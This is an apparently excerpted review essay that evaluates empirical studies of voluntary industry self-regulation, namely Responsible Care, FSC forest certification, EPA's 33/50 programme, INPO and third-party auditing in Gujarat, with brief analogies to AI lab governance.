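*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, using instrumental variables to address self-selection. It estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase of this size would offset about four years of that decline.

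A programme meant to reduce pollution could increase it if membership satisfies critics who would otherwise have pressed a company to clean up, because the company can then put less effort into cutting pollution.

The first set of instruments describes a company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too. The pressure in New Jersey should not affect emissions in Louisiana in any other way. The second set records whether the company belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began, and how common membership was in the plant's branch of the industry.

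The Dow argument is reasonable, but it fails if companies share methods or budgets between plants, as big companies often do. Earlier membership of the association is harder to defend as an instrument. A company already paying for a lobby against regulation may have had a different attitude to pollution from one that wasn't, and that attitude would have kept affecting its emissions after 1989.

The size of the increase is also uncertain. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants over the same years. Its main estimate for pollution per employee was not statistically different from zero, with a 95 per cent interval from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. Changes to the sample and the model moved the estimate outside that interval in the later study, which put the rise in pollution intensity at 15.1 per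 cent.

In the earlier version, a comparison without instruments showed that members' plants produced about 20 per cent more pollution per employee than other plants. Using instruments reduced this gap to between 3 and 5 per cent, so most of it arose because dirtier companies had joined. The instruments also passed a test of whether they gave consistent estimates, but this is only mildly reassuring because instruments with the same bias would pass too.

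Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrust some of the data behind King and Lenox's results. Plants report each year how their output has changed, and King and Lenox used these reports to estimate how large each plant had been in earlier years. But a plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors make a real effect harder to detect, which is another reason to be cautious about the fixed-effects result.

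None of these analyses found that members cut emissions faster than comparable non-members. That finding seems solid, but the claim that membership made plants dirtier depends on which version one believes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite another researcher, Givel, who concluded from the association's once-confidential documents that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The emissions results fit that view, but they would look much the same if companies had meant well and spent little on the programme.

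### Fewer accidents, by an uncertain amount

After the BP oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that offshore drillers set up a programme modelled on Responsible Care. At the time, nobody had tested whether Responsible Care reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran tested this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counting accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

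Responsible Care members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, and other plants had 1.12. Members' plants also tended to be bigger and more polluting, so the raw comparison is weak evidence of the programme's effect. Using an instrumental variable, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. With matching instead, their estimate was only 0.66.

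The two methods treat unrecorded traits differently. If the companies that joined had plants that were unusually dangerous in ways the data don't show, their matched partners were safer from the start, and matching understates the programme's benefit. The instrument is meant to correct for this. Its correction is large, implying that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The matched estimate implies a rate of about 2.25 without the programme, and so a reduction of about 29 per cent, which is easier to believe.

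Two of Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's instrumented estimates can't both be right. The estimated accident rate at members' plants without the programme is 4.31 per 100 for all accidents, but 6.70 per 100 for the subset that involved fires, leaks and similar process failures, or violations of rules related to the programme's codes. A subset can't be more frequent than the total. The likely explanation is that both figures are very imprecise. The estimated reductions in all accidents and in the subset are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent, and the reduction in fatal accidents isn't significant.

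The instrument is the share of a company's toxic emissions that US law classes as hazardous air pollutants. Companies must cut these pollutants with the best control technology achievable, whether or not they belong to Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a company with a high share has to clean up anyway, so it may as well join for the good publicity. They also argue that the share has no direct effect on accidents, because equipment that burns or absorbs waste gases doesn't guard machines or stop pressure building up in tanks.

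The second argument is fairly good, although companies with a high share may use different production processes, some of which are more dangerous than others. The first argument has a bigger problem, because Li and colleagues expected the opposite in their 2014 draft: that companies already paying to cut hazardous pollutants would be less willing to take on the costs of a voluntary programme. Both predictions are plausible, which weakens the case for the instrument.

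In an appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) fitted a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010. This time, companies with a high share were, if anything, less likely to be members, but neither this link nor the effect of membership on accidents was statistically significant over the whole period. Their data cover later years and different plants, so the programme may have prevented accidents early on and then stopped making a difference. Or the original instrument may never have worked properly.

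Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents in its first decade. The matched estimate of how many is more reliable than the instrumented one.

### Did outside audits help?

King and Lenox blamed Responsible Care's poor results on its lack of penalties. They suggested that such programmes need informed outsiders to check on members, as the government regulator did for the nuclear industry's programme. Researchers could test part of this idea using the 2005 certification rule, which required audits of members but not of other chemical companies.

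*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' and non-members' plants, using data on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no detectable effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

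One possible reason is that the audits were too weak. An auditor who checks only that a company sets and reviews goals can approve a company whose emissions are rising.

The accident study also covered very few accidents. In the 2014 draft, which used a larger sample, members' plants had 55 serious accidents in 16 years. There were 32 in the ten years before certification and 23 in the six years after it began, with none in 2004 or 2009. Li and colleagues estimated that certification added 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of about 0.44 to an increase of about 0.62. Members' plants averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 a year, so the results do not rule out that certification halved the accident rate.

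Plants report emissions every year, so there is more data on them, but the margin of error is still wide. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues covered 935 plants. Its main estimate in percentage terms was a rise in emissions of about 5 per cent, with an interval that included a fall of 12 per cent. The estimate in pounds was a fall of about 27,600 per plant, significant only at the 10 per cent level. There were also signs that members' emissions fell relative to other plants' in 2009 and 2010, possibly because the audits had a delayed benefit or because the recession hit members' products harder.

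Both drafts define certification in a way that makes an effect harder to find. They treat every member as certified from 2005, although companies had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Members had also known since 2002 that the audits were coming, so some may have improved before 2005.

These comparisons also could not detect whether the mix of member companies improved. The association refused to give Li and colleagues its membership records for 2002 to 2004, so they removed companies that had been members in 2001 but not in 2005. Vidovic and colleagues also left out plants that moved in or out of the programme. If the prospect of an audit persuaded the worst companies to leave, membership became a better sign of a clean company even if no plant changed its practices.

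Li and colleagues also suggest that members had already made the safety improvements that were in their own interest, which would explain their result. This is possible, but it depends on the shaky estimate of how much safer members had become. The explanation is less convincing for emissions. In Vidovic and colleagues' draft, members' plants released an average of 162,000 pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, compared with 90,000 at other plants. Size explains some of that difference, but members still had plenty of emissions to cut.

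Growing regulation may be a better explanation. By 2002 the law required members and non-members alike to do three-quarters of what the programme had originally asked for. Auditing members for those practices would not create much difference between the two groups.

Overall, the two studies are decent evidence that certification didn't produce a large, quick cut in emissions. They are very weak evidence about accidents.

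### Harm to the company and harm to outsiders

Taken at face value, the early studies suggest that Responsible Care made members' plants safer for workers but no cleaner for neighbours. This could be because an explosion can kill a company's own employees, wreck its equipment and stop production, whereas toxic gas that drifts off-site may cost the company nothing. A voluntary programme might help companies do what is already in their interest and achieve little where it isn't. This explanation is inferred from separate studies of accidents and emissions, and none of the researchers tested it directly.

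Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give a similar explanation but add the cost of improvements. Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs, and managers can prevent some accidents just by being more attentive, especially as workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting emissions usually requires new equipment, and the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals on the list. Accidents may therefore have fallen because they hurt the company, because they were cheap to prevent, or both, and the data don't show which.

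If the inference is right, outside audits should matter most where self-interest is weakest, so certification should reduce emissions and make little difference to accidents. In 2014, Li and colleagues believed this had happened, because an early version of the emissions study had found that emissions fell after certification. The published version found no such effect. This is only weak evidence against the inference, because the audits didn't check emission levels.

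Employers had to report accidents that killed or injured their workers, so the accident data would not include a leak that poisoned a neighbourhood but harmed no employees. Most of the victims at Bhopal lived near the plant. Even if Responsible Care reduced the accidents in the data by 69 per cent, we wouldn't know whether it had made a disaster like Bhopal less likely.

A fairer test would compare emissions that expose a company to fines and lawsuits with emissions that are legal and hard to trace. If self-interest explains the pattern, members should have cut the first kind faster, after allowing for the cost of cutting each.

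The inference is plausible but rests heavily on an accident estimate that may be much too large. If the inference is right and carries over to AI, a voluntary programme among frontier labs should do more to prevent the theft of their models than to prevent customers from using those models to harm third parties.

### The industry's own figures

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that its members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 per cent since 2017. It also reports that emissions relative to output fell by 39 per cent for sulphur oxides, 15 per cent for nitrogen oxides and 14 per cent for greenhouse gases. Nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo third-party audits.

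3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* reports that the association's head, Chris Jahn, called 2023 its members' safest year yet. Recordable injuries among employees fell from 0.74 per 100 full-time workers in 2022 to 0.64 in 2023, and no employees or contractors died. Jahn credited the programme's development over the years and the association's training.

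The improvements may be real, but the figures don't show that Responsible Care caused them, because they include no comparison with non-members. In King and Lenox's data, the whole industry's emissions nearly halved, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Members could still have published impressive figures in 1996 by showing only their own emissions. Intensity figures also ignore growth. A company that emits 14 per cent less per tonne of product but makes 16 per cent more product emits about as much as before.

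These findings may not apply to the current programme, because the studies end in 2010 and the association added a code on process safety in 2012. The researchers also measured only toxic emissions and serious accidents. The codes cover much else, and King and Lenox accepted that members might have done better on some of it. Researchers could repeat the comparisons for the current programme if they had membership records and injury rates for individual plants.

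## Field comparisons of certified and uncertified forests

Responsible Care's auditors checked whether a chemical company had a system for setting goals, but the company chose the goals. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has people from outside the timber industry help write its standard, which covers the condition of the forest itself. If Responsible Care failed to cut emissions because its rules were too weak, FSC should have done better.

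### How a forest earns the label

A coalition of environmental groups founded FSC in 1993, after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a treaty against tropical deforestation. Its standard has ten principles and dozens of more detailed criteria. Among other things, companies must protect threatened species, respect Indigenous people's rights and not convert natural forest to other uses. *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, 2025) explains that FSC's members sit in environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a northern and a southern half, to balance their influence. National versions of the standard can adapt it to local conditions but can't go below the international minimum.

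Accredited certifying bodies, not FSC itself, audit a forest before granting a five-year certificate. They return every year and can withdraw the certificate if the manager doesn't correct faults. Sawmills and traders need a separate certificate so that buyers can trace the wood. The company seeking certification normally pays for the audits, which gives auditors a reason to keep their clients happy. Economists have studied this problem experimentally in other industries.

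In return, the company hopes for higher prices or access to buyers who insist on the label. Rana and Sills (2017), in *Does certification change the trajectory of tree cover in working forests*, write that these benefits "have proved elusive". *Effectiveness and economic viability of forest certification*, a systematic review, classed half of the effects on economic viability as positive, a third as negative and the rest as mixed. Few communities or small landowners in the tropics take part, because they face high barriers.

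### Competition from industry labels

Timber companies that disliked FSC's terms soon had alternatives. The American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's trade body, started the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). In 1999 European forestry associations founded the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which lets national bodies write their own standards and endorses those that meet its benchmark. PEFC and FSC both use outside auditors, but according to Dröge and colleagues, FSC has stricter rules on auditor independence. By 2019 PEFC covered 320 million hectares and FSC just over 200 million.

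Competition of this kind could loosen standards if FSC has to relax its rules to keep companies from leaving, or tighten them if the industry's label has to look credible beside FSC's. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, point out that researchers had disagreed about this partly because they meant different things by a strict standard. A standard can be stricter because it covers more issues, specifies more precisely what companies must do, or requires better performance.

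Judge-Lord and colleagues found that FSC and SFI had both become more prescriptive in the United States, FSC more than SFI. FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, whereas many of SFI's may have benefited them. Counting rules would therefore overstate how demanding SFI's changes were.

These results are good evidence against a race to the bottom in the United States, but they don't show that competition caused the two labels to tighten their standards. Both might have done so anyway. In its early years, FSC also made some of its principles easier for industry to accept.

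Large timber companies in Chile set up the CERTFOR label as an alternative to FSC, then adopted FSC as well under pressure from international markets. *The impacts of forest certification for Chilean forestry businesses* credits both labels with getting companies to obey the law, and FSC with getting them to go beyond it. Dröge and colleagues cite a matched comparison by Heilmayr and Lambin, which found that FSC certification reduced the conversion of natural forest to plantations by 13 per cent.

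That comparison also covered CERTFOR and a moratorium on clearing that companies had negotiated with campaigners. The schemes that involved several parties had the largest effect, according to Stanford University's *Stanford researchers find effective recipe for slowing deforestation*. But the total effect was small. The three schemes had aimed to stop deforestation completely, but together they reduced it by nearly 4,000 hectares, according to Mongabay's *Market based conservation programs slow deforestation in Chile study finds* (2016).

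### Tree cover in Mexico and Brazil

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, studied Mexico, which had the third-highest number of FSC certificates in the developing world. Using matching and difference-in-differences, they found no detectable effect of certification on deforestation in any period or type of forest they looked at.

*Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, the 2015 draft by Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, used annual satellite data from 2001 to 2012 on 64 forests that held a certificate at some point and 2,946 that never did. The researchers matched each certified forest with up to four others in the same region, using traits such as size, altitude and distance from a city. They also gave every forest its own baseline, as King and Lenox had done for chemical companies.

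On average, about 0.1 per cent of a forest's area was cleared each year. In the matched sample, certification appeared to raise this by 0.03 percentage points, but the draft's rounded figures are compatible with anything from about a quarter less clearing to about four-fifths more. The study is therefore decent evidence that certification didn't come close to stopping deforestation in Mexico, but poor evidence that it had no effect.

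There are good reasons to expect a small effect. Early certification campaigns in Mexico concentrated on forests that were already better managed than most. Blackman and colleagues read more than 1,000 corrections that auditors had demanded from 35 Mexican forests. Most concerned minor procedures, and the emphasis was on social, economic and legal matters. Satellites record clearings but miss much of the gradual damage that careless logging does to standing forest, so FSC may have reduced that damage without any change in the figures.

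Results from the Brazilian Amazon are more encouraging. Rana and Sills (2024), in *Inviting oversight*, examined forest loss between 2001 and 2019 in the states of Pará and Rondônia. They compared small squares of certified forest with matching squares in forests that were also legally designated for sustainable management but were not certified, or not yet certified. Certified areas lost less forest, although the result was not fully robust in every region. FSC has promoted the study as evidence that certification is particularly powerful where government is weak.

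Rana and Sills (2017) studied only ten certified forests, in Brazil, Gabon and Indonesia, so they used the synthetic control method. They compared each certified forest with a weighted mixture of uncertified forests that had lost trees at a similar rate before certification. After certification, the certified forests usually lost fewer trees than their mixtures, but the difference was rarely statistically significant.

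In Brazil, certification was followed by consistently fewer small gaps in the canopy, which probably came from logging, but by no consistent change in large clearings, which were more likely to be new farmland. This is what one would expect if certified companies logged more carefully but struggled to keep other people from clearing the land.

### Large mammals in Gabon and the Republic of Congo

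Logging companies in central Africa typically take only a few valuable species of tree, but they build roads to reach them, and hunters use the roads. A forest can therefore lose most of its animals while keeping its trees, and satellite studies of tree cover can't detect that loss.

Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, compared mammals in certified and uncertified forests using camera traps, which take photographs when an animal passes. They paired each of seven certified logging concessions, areas that the state leases to timber companies, with the nearest similar uncertified one. In each of the 14 concessions they set out 28 to 36 cameras on a one-kilometre grid, usually for two or three months. The cameras took nearly 1.3 million photographs and recorded 55 mammal species.

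Encounters with mammals above 100 kilograms, such as forest elephants, were 2.7 times as frequent in certified concessions as in uncertified ones. The ratio was 2.5 for mammals of 30 to 100 kilograms and 3.5 for those of 10 to 30 kilograms. Encounter rates did not differ for mammals below 10 kilograms. Field teams also found cartridges, snares and hunting camps at fewer camera sites in certified concessions.

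Hunting is a convincing explanation. Hunters prefer large animals, which breed slowly and take longer to recover. If certified forests simply had more food or clearer views for the cameras, small animals should have turned up more often too. Certified companies also take steps against hunting. Utrecht University's *FSC-certification of tropical forests proves beneficial for gorillas and elephants* lists closing old roads, setting up checkpoints on main routes, sending out anti-poaching patrols and supplying local people with other meat and fish. The study can't separate the effects of these measures, so it's unclear whether a company could get most of the benefit just by closing roads.

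The main weakness is that nobody ran cameras in these concessions before certification. A certified concession might have 27 elephant sightings for every 10 in the concession next door. Certification may have prevented a large loss if both once had 27, but it may have achieved nothing if the gap already existed when the company applied. Zwerts and colleagues matched the sites on altitude and on distance to roads, rivers, villages and protected areas, which makes a large natural gap less likely. But they couldn't match on how much the company cared about wildlife, and a company that already ran patrols would find certification cheaper.

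The sample is also small. The pattern for mammals above 10 kilograms held in all seven pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times if the pairs were independent, but they weren't entirely independent because five companies ran the seven certified concessions. Another certified company in the region refused to let the researchers in. Encounter rates also depend on both how many animals there are and how much they move, although a change in movement alone seems unlikely to explain ratios this large.

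The World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF) and the Wildlife Conservation Society backed the research and employ some of its authors. Conservation groups have generally favoured FSC, so these backers may have hoped it would do well. But the fixed grid left the researchers little freedom over where to put each camera. The lack of baseline data is a much bigger worry than the funding.

Other wildlife studies have found less uniform results. Matias, Cagnacci and Rosalino (2024), in *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity*, reviewed 57 studies, most from the Americas and Europe. Their pooled results showed more plant species in certified areas, while the effect on mammals depended on the species' ecological traits. Places where hunting is a minor threat probably won't show ratios as large as those from central Africa.

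### What certification adds to the law

Governments in the Congo Basin already require logging companies to have a management plan. The company surveys its trees, divides the concession into blocks, and logs each block once every 25 to 30 years. It sets aside areas for conservation and for villages, and is supposed to control access to old logging roads. The government approves the plan or sends it back.

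Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues (2020), in *Do forest-management plans and FSC certification help avoid deforestation in the Congo*, compared concessions with and without approved plans in Cameroon, the Central African Republic, the Republic of Congo and Gabon. Between 2000 and 2010, matched concessions without a plan lost an average of 921 hectares of forest. Concessions whose plans were approved between 2000 and 2005 lost 681 hectares (74 per cent) less. Plans approved after 2005 had no detectable effect by 2010.

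The figure of 74 per cent may be too high. Tritsch and colleagues found a reduction of 53 per cent when they sampled individual points in the forest instead of whole concessions. When they compared changes since the 1990s, to allow for earlier differences between the concessions, the effect of the early plans was no longer statistically significant. They trust this test less, because the satellite images from the 1990s were poor and some of the concessions weren't active then. Still, companies chose when to submit their plans, and those that submitted early may have been better managed from the start.

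Certified concessions lost 48 per cent less forest than concessions without plans. That result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it doesn't isolate the effect of certification, because a company needs an approved plan before it can apply for certification. Tritsch and colleagues found no significant difference in deforestation between certified concessions and those that had only a plan. However, FSC certification began in the region only in 2005, so no company had held a certificate for more than five years. If the legal plans also took more than five years to show an effect, the test came too early to judge FSC certification fairly.

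In principle, certification should add most where the law is poorly enforced. Companies in the region had three years to prepare a plan, but on average it took nine years from receiving a permit to getting a plan approved. Approval didn't guarantee that a company followed its plan. An FSC auditor visits every year to check, which an understaffed forestry ministry may not do.

The mammal results fit this explanation. Gabon and the Republic of Congo required plans from all companies, certified or not, yet certified and uncertified concessions differed greatly in large animals. Companies with a plan but no auditor may have protected the timber they hoped to harvest again and neglected the wildlife, which earned them nothing. That would match Responsible Care, whose members seem to have more readily prevented accidents that hurt the company than emissions that hurt the neighbours. But the two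 African studies cover different concessions in different decades, so this is only a plausible guess.

California's SB 53 resembles the law on management plans in that AI developers write most of their own safety frameworks. If the comparison holds, voluntary certification would add little for a lab whose regulator already checks that it follows its framework, and more for a lab that nobody checks.

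### Studies of whole countries

The newest studies test whether certification reduces forest loss across entire countries. Dröge and colleagues examined more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019 and found no significant link between the share of forest certified by either FSC or PEFC and the rate of loss. *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* (Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, 2026) reported the same result for 2013 to 2023.

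These results are weak evidence on whether certification works inside certified forests, because only about a tenth of the world's forest is certified. If certification halved the loss there and forests everywhere were otherwise equally at risk, total loss would fall by 5 per cent. In Taylor and colleagues' data, annual global loss varied between 21 and 32 million hectares, so an effect of that size would be hard to see. Some earlier studies found less deforestation in countries with more FSC forest, but they used government-reported figures instead of satellite data.

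Researchers could compare certified and uncertified forests much better if they had maps of the certified areas. FSC has boundary data for certified forests but doesn't publish it, and PEFC doesn't provide full maps. Taylor and colleagues therefore couldn't compare forest loss inside and outside certified areas. An organisation that wants credit for protecting forests could strengthen its case by releasing this data, unless it expects the results to be bad.

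The national studies show that certification hasn't been enough to change a country's overall rate of forest loss, which matters to governments that promised in 2021 to end deforestation by 2030. Around 85 per cent of certified forest is in Europe and North America, although the original concern was tropical forests. Taylor and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found signs of logging or clearing moving from certified to uncertified land. If that happens often, good results inside certified forests overstate the benefit of certification.

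Reviews of local studies are more favourable. *Effectiveness and economic viability of forest certification* classed 54 per cent of the effects on deforestation as positive and 46 per cent as neutral. For forest degradation, meaning damage to forest that remains standing, 70 per cent were positive. But this count gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one. In Cameroon, for example, researchers found a 0.03 per cent reduction in forest loss in one of four regions. Doswald, Murat and Prowse (2025) included only studies with strong methods in their review for the Green Climate Fund, *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests*. They found too few comparable studies of certification to calculate an average effect.

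### Does certification work better where government is weak?

The evidence that certification reduces harm is stronger for hunting and logging damage than for deforestation. A logging company can close a road or fell trees with less damage to nearby trees, and an auditor can check that it did. But farmers and ranchers whom the company doesn't employ cause much of the deforestation in the tropics.

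It is less clear whether certification is more useful where government is weak. Rana and Sills conclude from Brazil that certification can help most where government capacity is low and the pressure to clear land is high. A matched comparison in Sweden lends some support, as it found that neither FSC nor PEFC reduced forest degradation. A likely reason is that Swedish forest owners already had to meet fairly demanding rules.

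Certification may not achieve more where governments enforce forest laws weakly. In Mexico, the agency that checked logging permits lacked money and staff, especially in the early years of Blackman and colleagues' study, yet certification had no detectable effect on deforestation. Other researchers who interviewed timber companies and landowners in Ecuador and Bolivia thought certification was unlikely to achieve much where the government had little capacity to manage forestry. Taylor and colleagues found no sign that the effect of certification varied with national income, though income is a crude measure of how well a country enforces its forest laws.

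These findings may be compatible if certification can replace some functions of government but not others. An FSC auditor can do the work of a missing forestry inspector by checking whether the company follows its plan. But if settlers move in along a logging road, the auditor can't evict them and can only threaten to withdraw the company's certificate. Certification would then help most where the state can protect a company's land from outsiders but can't supervise the company itself.

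## Other voluntary programmes and the role of independent auditors

Voluntary programmes differ in what happens to a member that breaks its promises, and in who would find out. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* ranks codes by how far outsiders can trust them. Codes under which managers only have to declare their commitment rank lowest. Codes that also require policies, targets and audits rank higher, and those that require members to publish their results rank highest. The American textile industry's code called for members to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental problems. The chemical distributors' code required members to stop selling to customers whose practices were inconsistent with it.

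Nash ranks the codes' requirements, but a code with strict requirements may still achieve little. To find out which requirements reduce harm, researchers need to compare programmes that enforce their commitments in different ways.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. That July the EPA (1991) announced the first 200 or so pledges and gave the national targets as a 33 per cent cut by 1992 and a 50 per cent cut by 1995, both from 1988 levels. It eventually invited more than 8,000 companies, and about 1,300 joined. They faced no penalty for missing the targets or dropping out, and the most successful received certificates. But plants had to file yearly reports by law, and anyone could use these to see whether emissions had fallen.

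The EPA declared the programme a success. *Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) reports the agency's calculation that participants had cut their releases by 51 per cent and non-participants by 38 per cent. However, the 1988 baseline let companies count cuts they had made before the programme existed. The programme also began soon after the government first published each plant's releases, and the bad publicity may have been enough to make companies act.

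*EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found that joining the programme significantly reduced chemical companies' toxic releases from 1991 to 1993. Joining also lowered their current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) looked at 19 industries up to 1995 and concluded that the fall in emissions was a trend independent of the programme. Both findings could be right if participants made cuts early and other companies caught up. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) found a similar pattern in Climate Wise, a federal programme on greenhouse gases, where participants' improvements disappeared after a year or two.

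The verdict on 33/50 also depends on the control group. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, give these reductions in releases between 1991 and 1995:

| Group | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Companies listed on the stock market | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Plants of listed companies that had joined | 46.3% | 42.8% |
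| Plants of all companies that had joined | 52.3% | 39.5% |

Participating companies cut their releases by about 42 per cent whether or not the comparison includes unlisted companies. The programme looks successful in the full data only because thousands of unlisted non-participants made smaller cuts. Listed companies make a fairer comparison because they are probably more alike in size and public visibility. Among them, the programme seems to have had no effect.

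Vidovic and Khanna's main analysis in 2011 was narrower, covering only plants whose parent companies had joined. It compared 126 plants that had made their own pledge with 1,908 that hadn't. The parent company would get the good publicity either way, so the comparison was meant to test whether a pledge works without a reward. But if a company that joined cleaned up all its plants, the comparison would show no effect even though the programme had worked.

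The results are also very imprecise. In one model, plants that made a pledge released 43 per cent less than the others, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 75 per cent less to 29 per cent more. In a model that allowed for government inspections, the reduction was 57 per cent and statistically significant, although the paper concludes that there was no effect in any case. A larger sample of 8,583 plants showed no significant effect, and a different analysis of that sample suggested that pledging increased emissions. I would not put much weight on any of these estimates.

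Even a well-matched control group misleads if the programme also changes how that group behaves. In 2007 Ohio invited 100 of its most polluting plants to join a similar programme. Griffiths and colleagues found that air emissions fell significantly at invited plants, whether or not they joined. Perhaps managers read the invitation as a sign that the regulator was watching them. Ohio had picked plants with high emissions in 2005, and emissions at some of them would probably have fallen anyway. But if invitations do reduce emissions, comparing companies that accepted with companies that refused, as the 2007 study of 33/50 did, understates what 33/50 achieved.

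Hoang and colleagues followed about 20,000 plants until 2013 to see whether the reductions lasted. They estimate that participants cut the targeted chemicals, weighted by toxicity, by as much as 66 per cent during the programme and by a further 20 to 30 per cent after it ended. They suggest that companies had invested in new technology and changed their habits, and didn't reverse these changes when the EPA stopped issuing certificates.

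However, Hoang and colleagues also found that participants later cut other toxic chemicals, which the programme had never covered, by up to 60 per cent. They regard this as a spillover from the programme. But the companies that joined may have been improving faster for reasons unrelated to the programme, in which case the estimates for the targeted chemicals are also too high.

### Peer inspections of nuclear plants

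In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at one another's plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined the whole industry.

Every American company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to INPO. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies, who know what good practice looks like. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others. A company with poor grades therefore comes under pressure from its peers, and possibly from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which can shut a plant down.

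Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator mattered. INPO had criticised the plant for years, with little result. In 1987 the commission closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board about senior management's failings, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure achieved much more once the plant was closed and losing money.

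Unplanned reactor shutdowns in the United States fell by more than half during the 1980s, but it's hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and companies lose money whenever a reactor stands idle. Every company joined INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare them with.

Peach Bottom is good evidence that an industry body can help to remove a member's managers, which the record of Responsible Care gives no reason to expect. It doesn't show how many accidents INPO prevented. Researchers might get a better estimate by comparing plants that INPO inspected early with those it inspected later, as long as it didn't start with the worst ones.

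### Certifying a management system

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how companies manage their effects on the environment. A company has to adopt a policy, set targets, monitor its progress and correct failures. An outside auditor checks that it does these things, but the standard sets no limit on emissions. Hoang and colleagues call this approach "control without command". They call 33/50 "command without control", because it set targets and left companies to decide how to meet them.

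The evidence on ISO 14001 is fairly favourable. Hoang and colleagues cite two studies that found joining reduced emissions (Potoski and Prakash 2005; Russo 2002) and one that found it improved legal compliance in China (McGuire 2014). Hoang's co-authors, McGuire and Prakash, each worked on one of these studies. The result from China fits the idea that outside auditors are more useful where the government checks less.

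This is puzzling, because Responsible Care's auditors also certified management systems and had no detectable effect. The studies may have compared different things. Responsible Care's members had followed its codes for more than a decade before the audits began, so the studies of that programme measured only what the audits added. A company that adopts ISO 14001, however, may get a new management system and an auditor at the same time. Self-selection could also explain some of the difference.

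### The Gujarat experiment

A company hires its own ISO 14001 auditor and can choose a different one next time. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when this arrangement changes. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the law there has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its pollution and reports to the regulator.

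Plants chose their own auditors and paid them about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years, while the rest continued as before. Because the assignment was random, self-selection can't explain the results, though it might in every study of a voluntary programme discussed so far.

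The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Technicians from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure 20 per cent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. These were called back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

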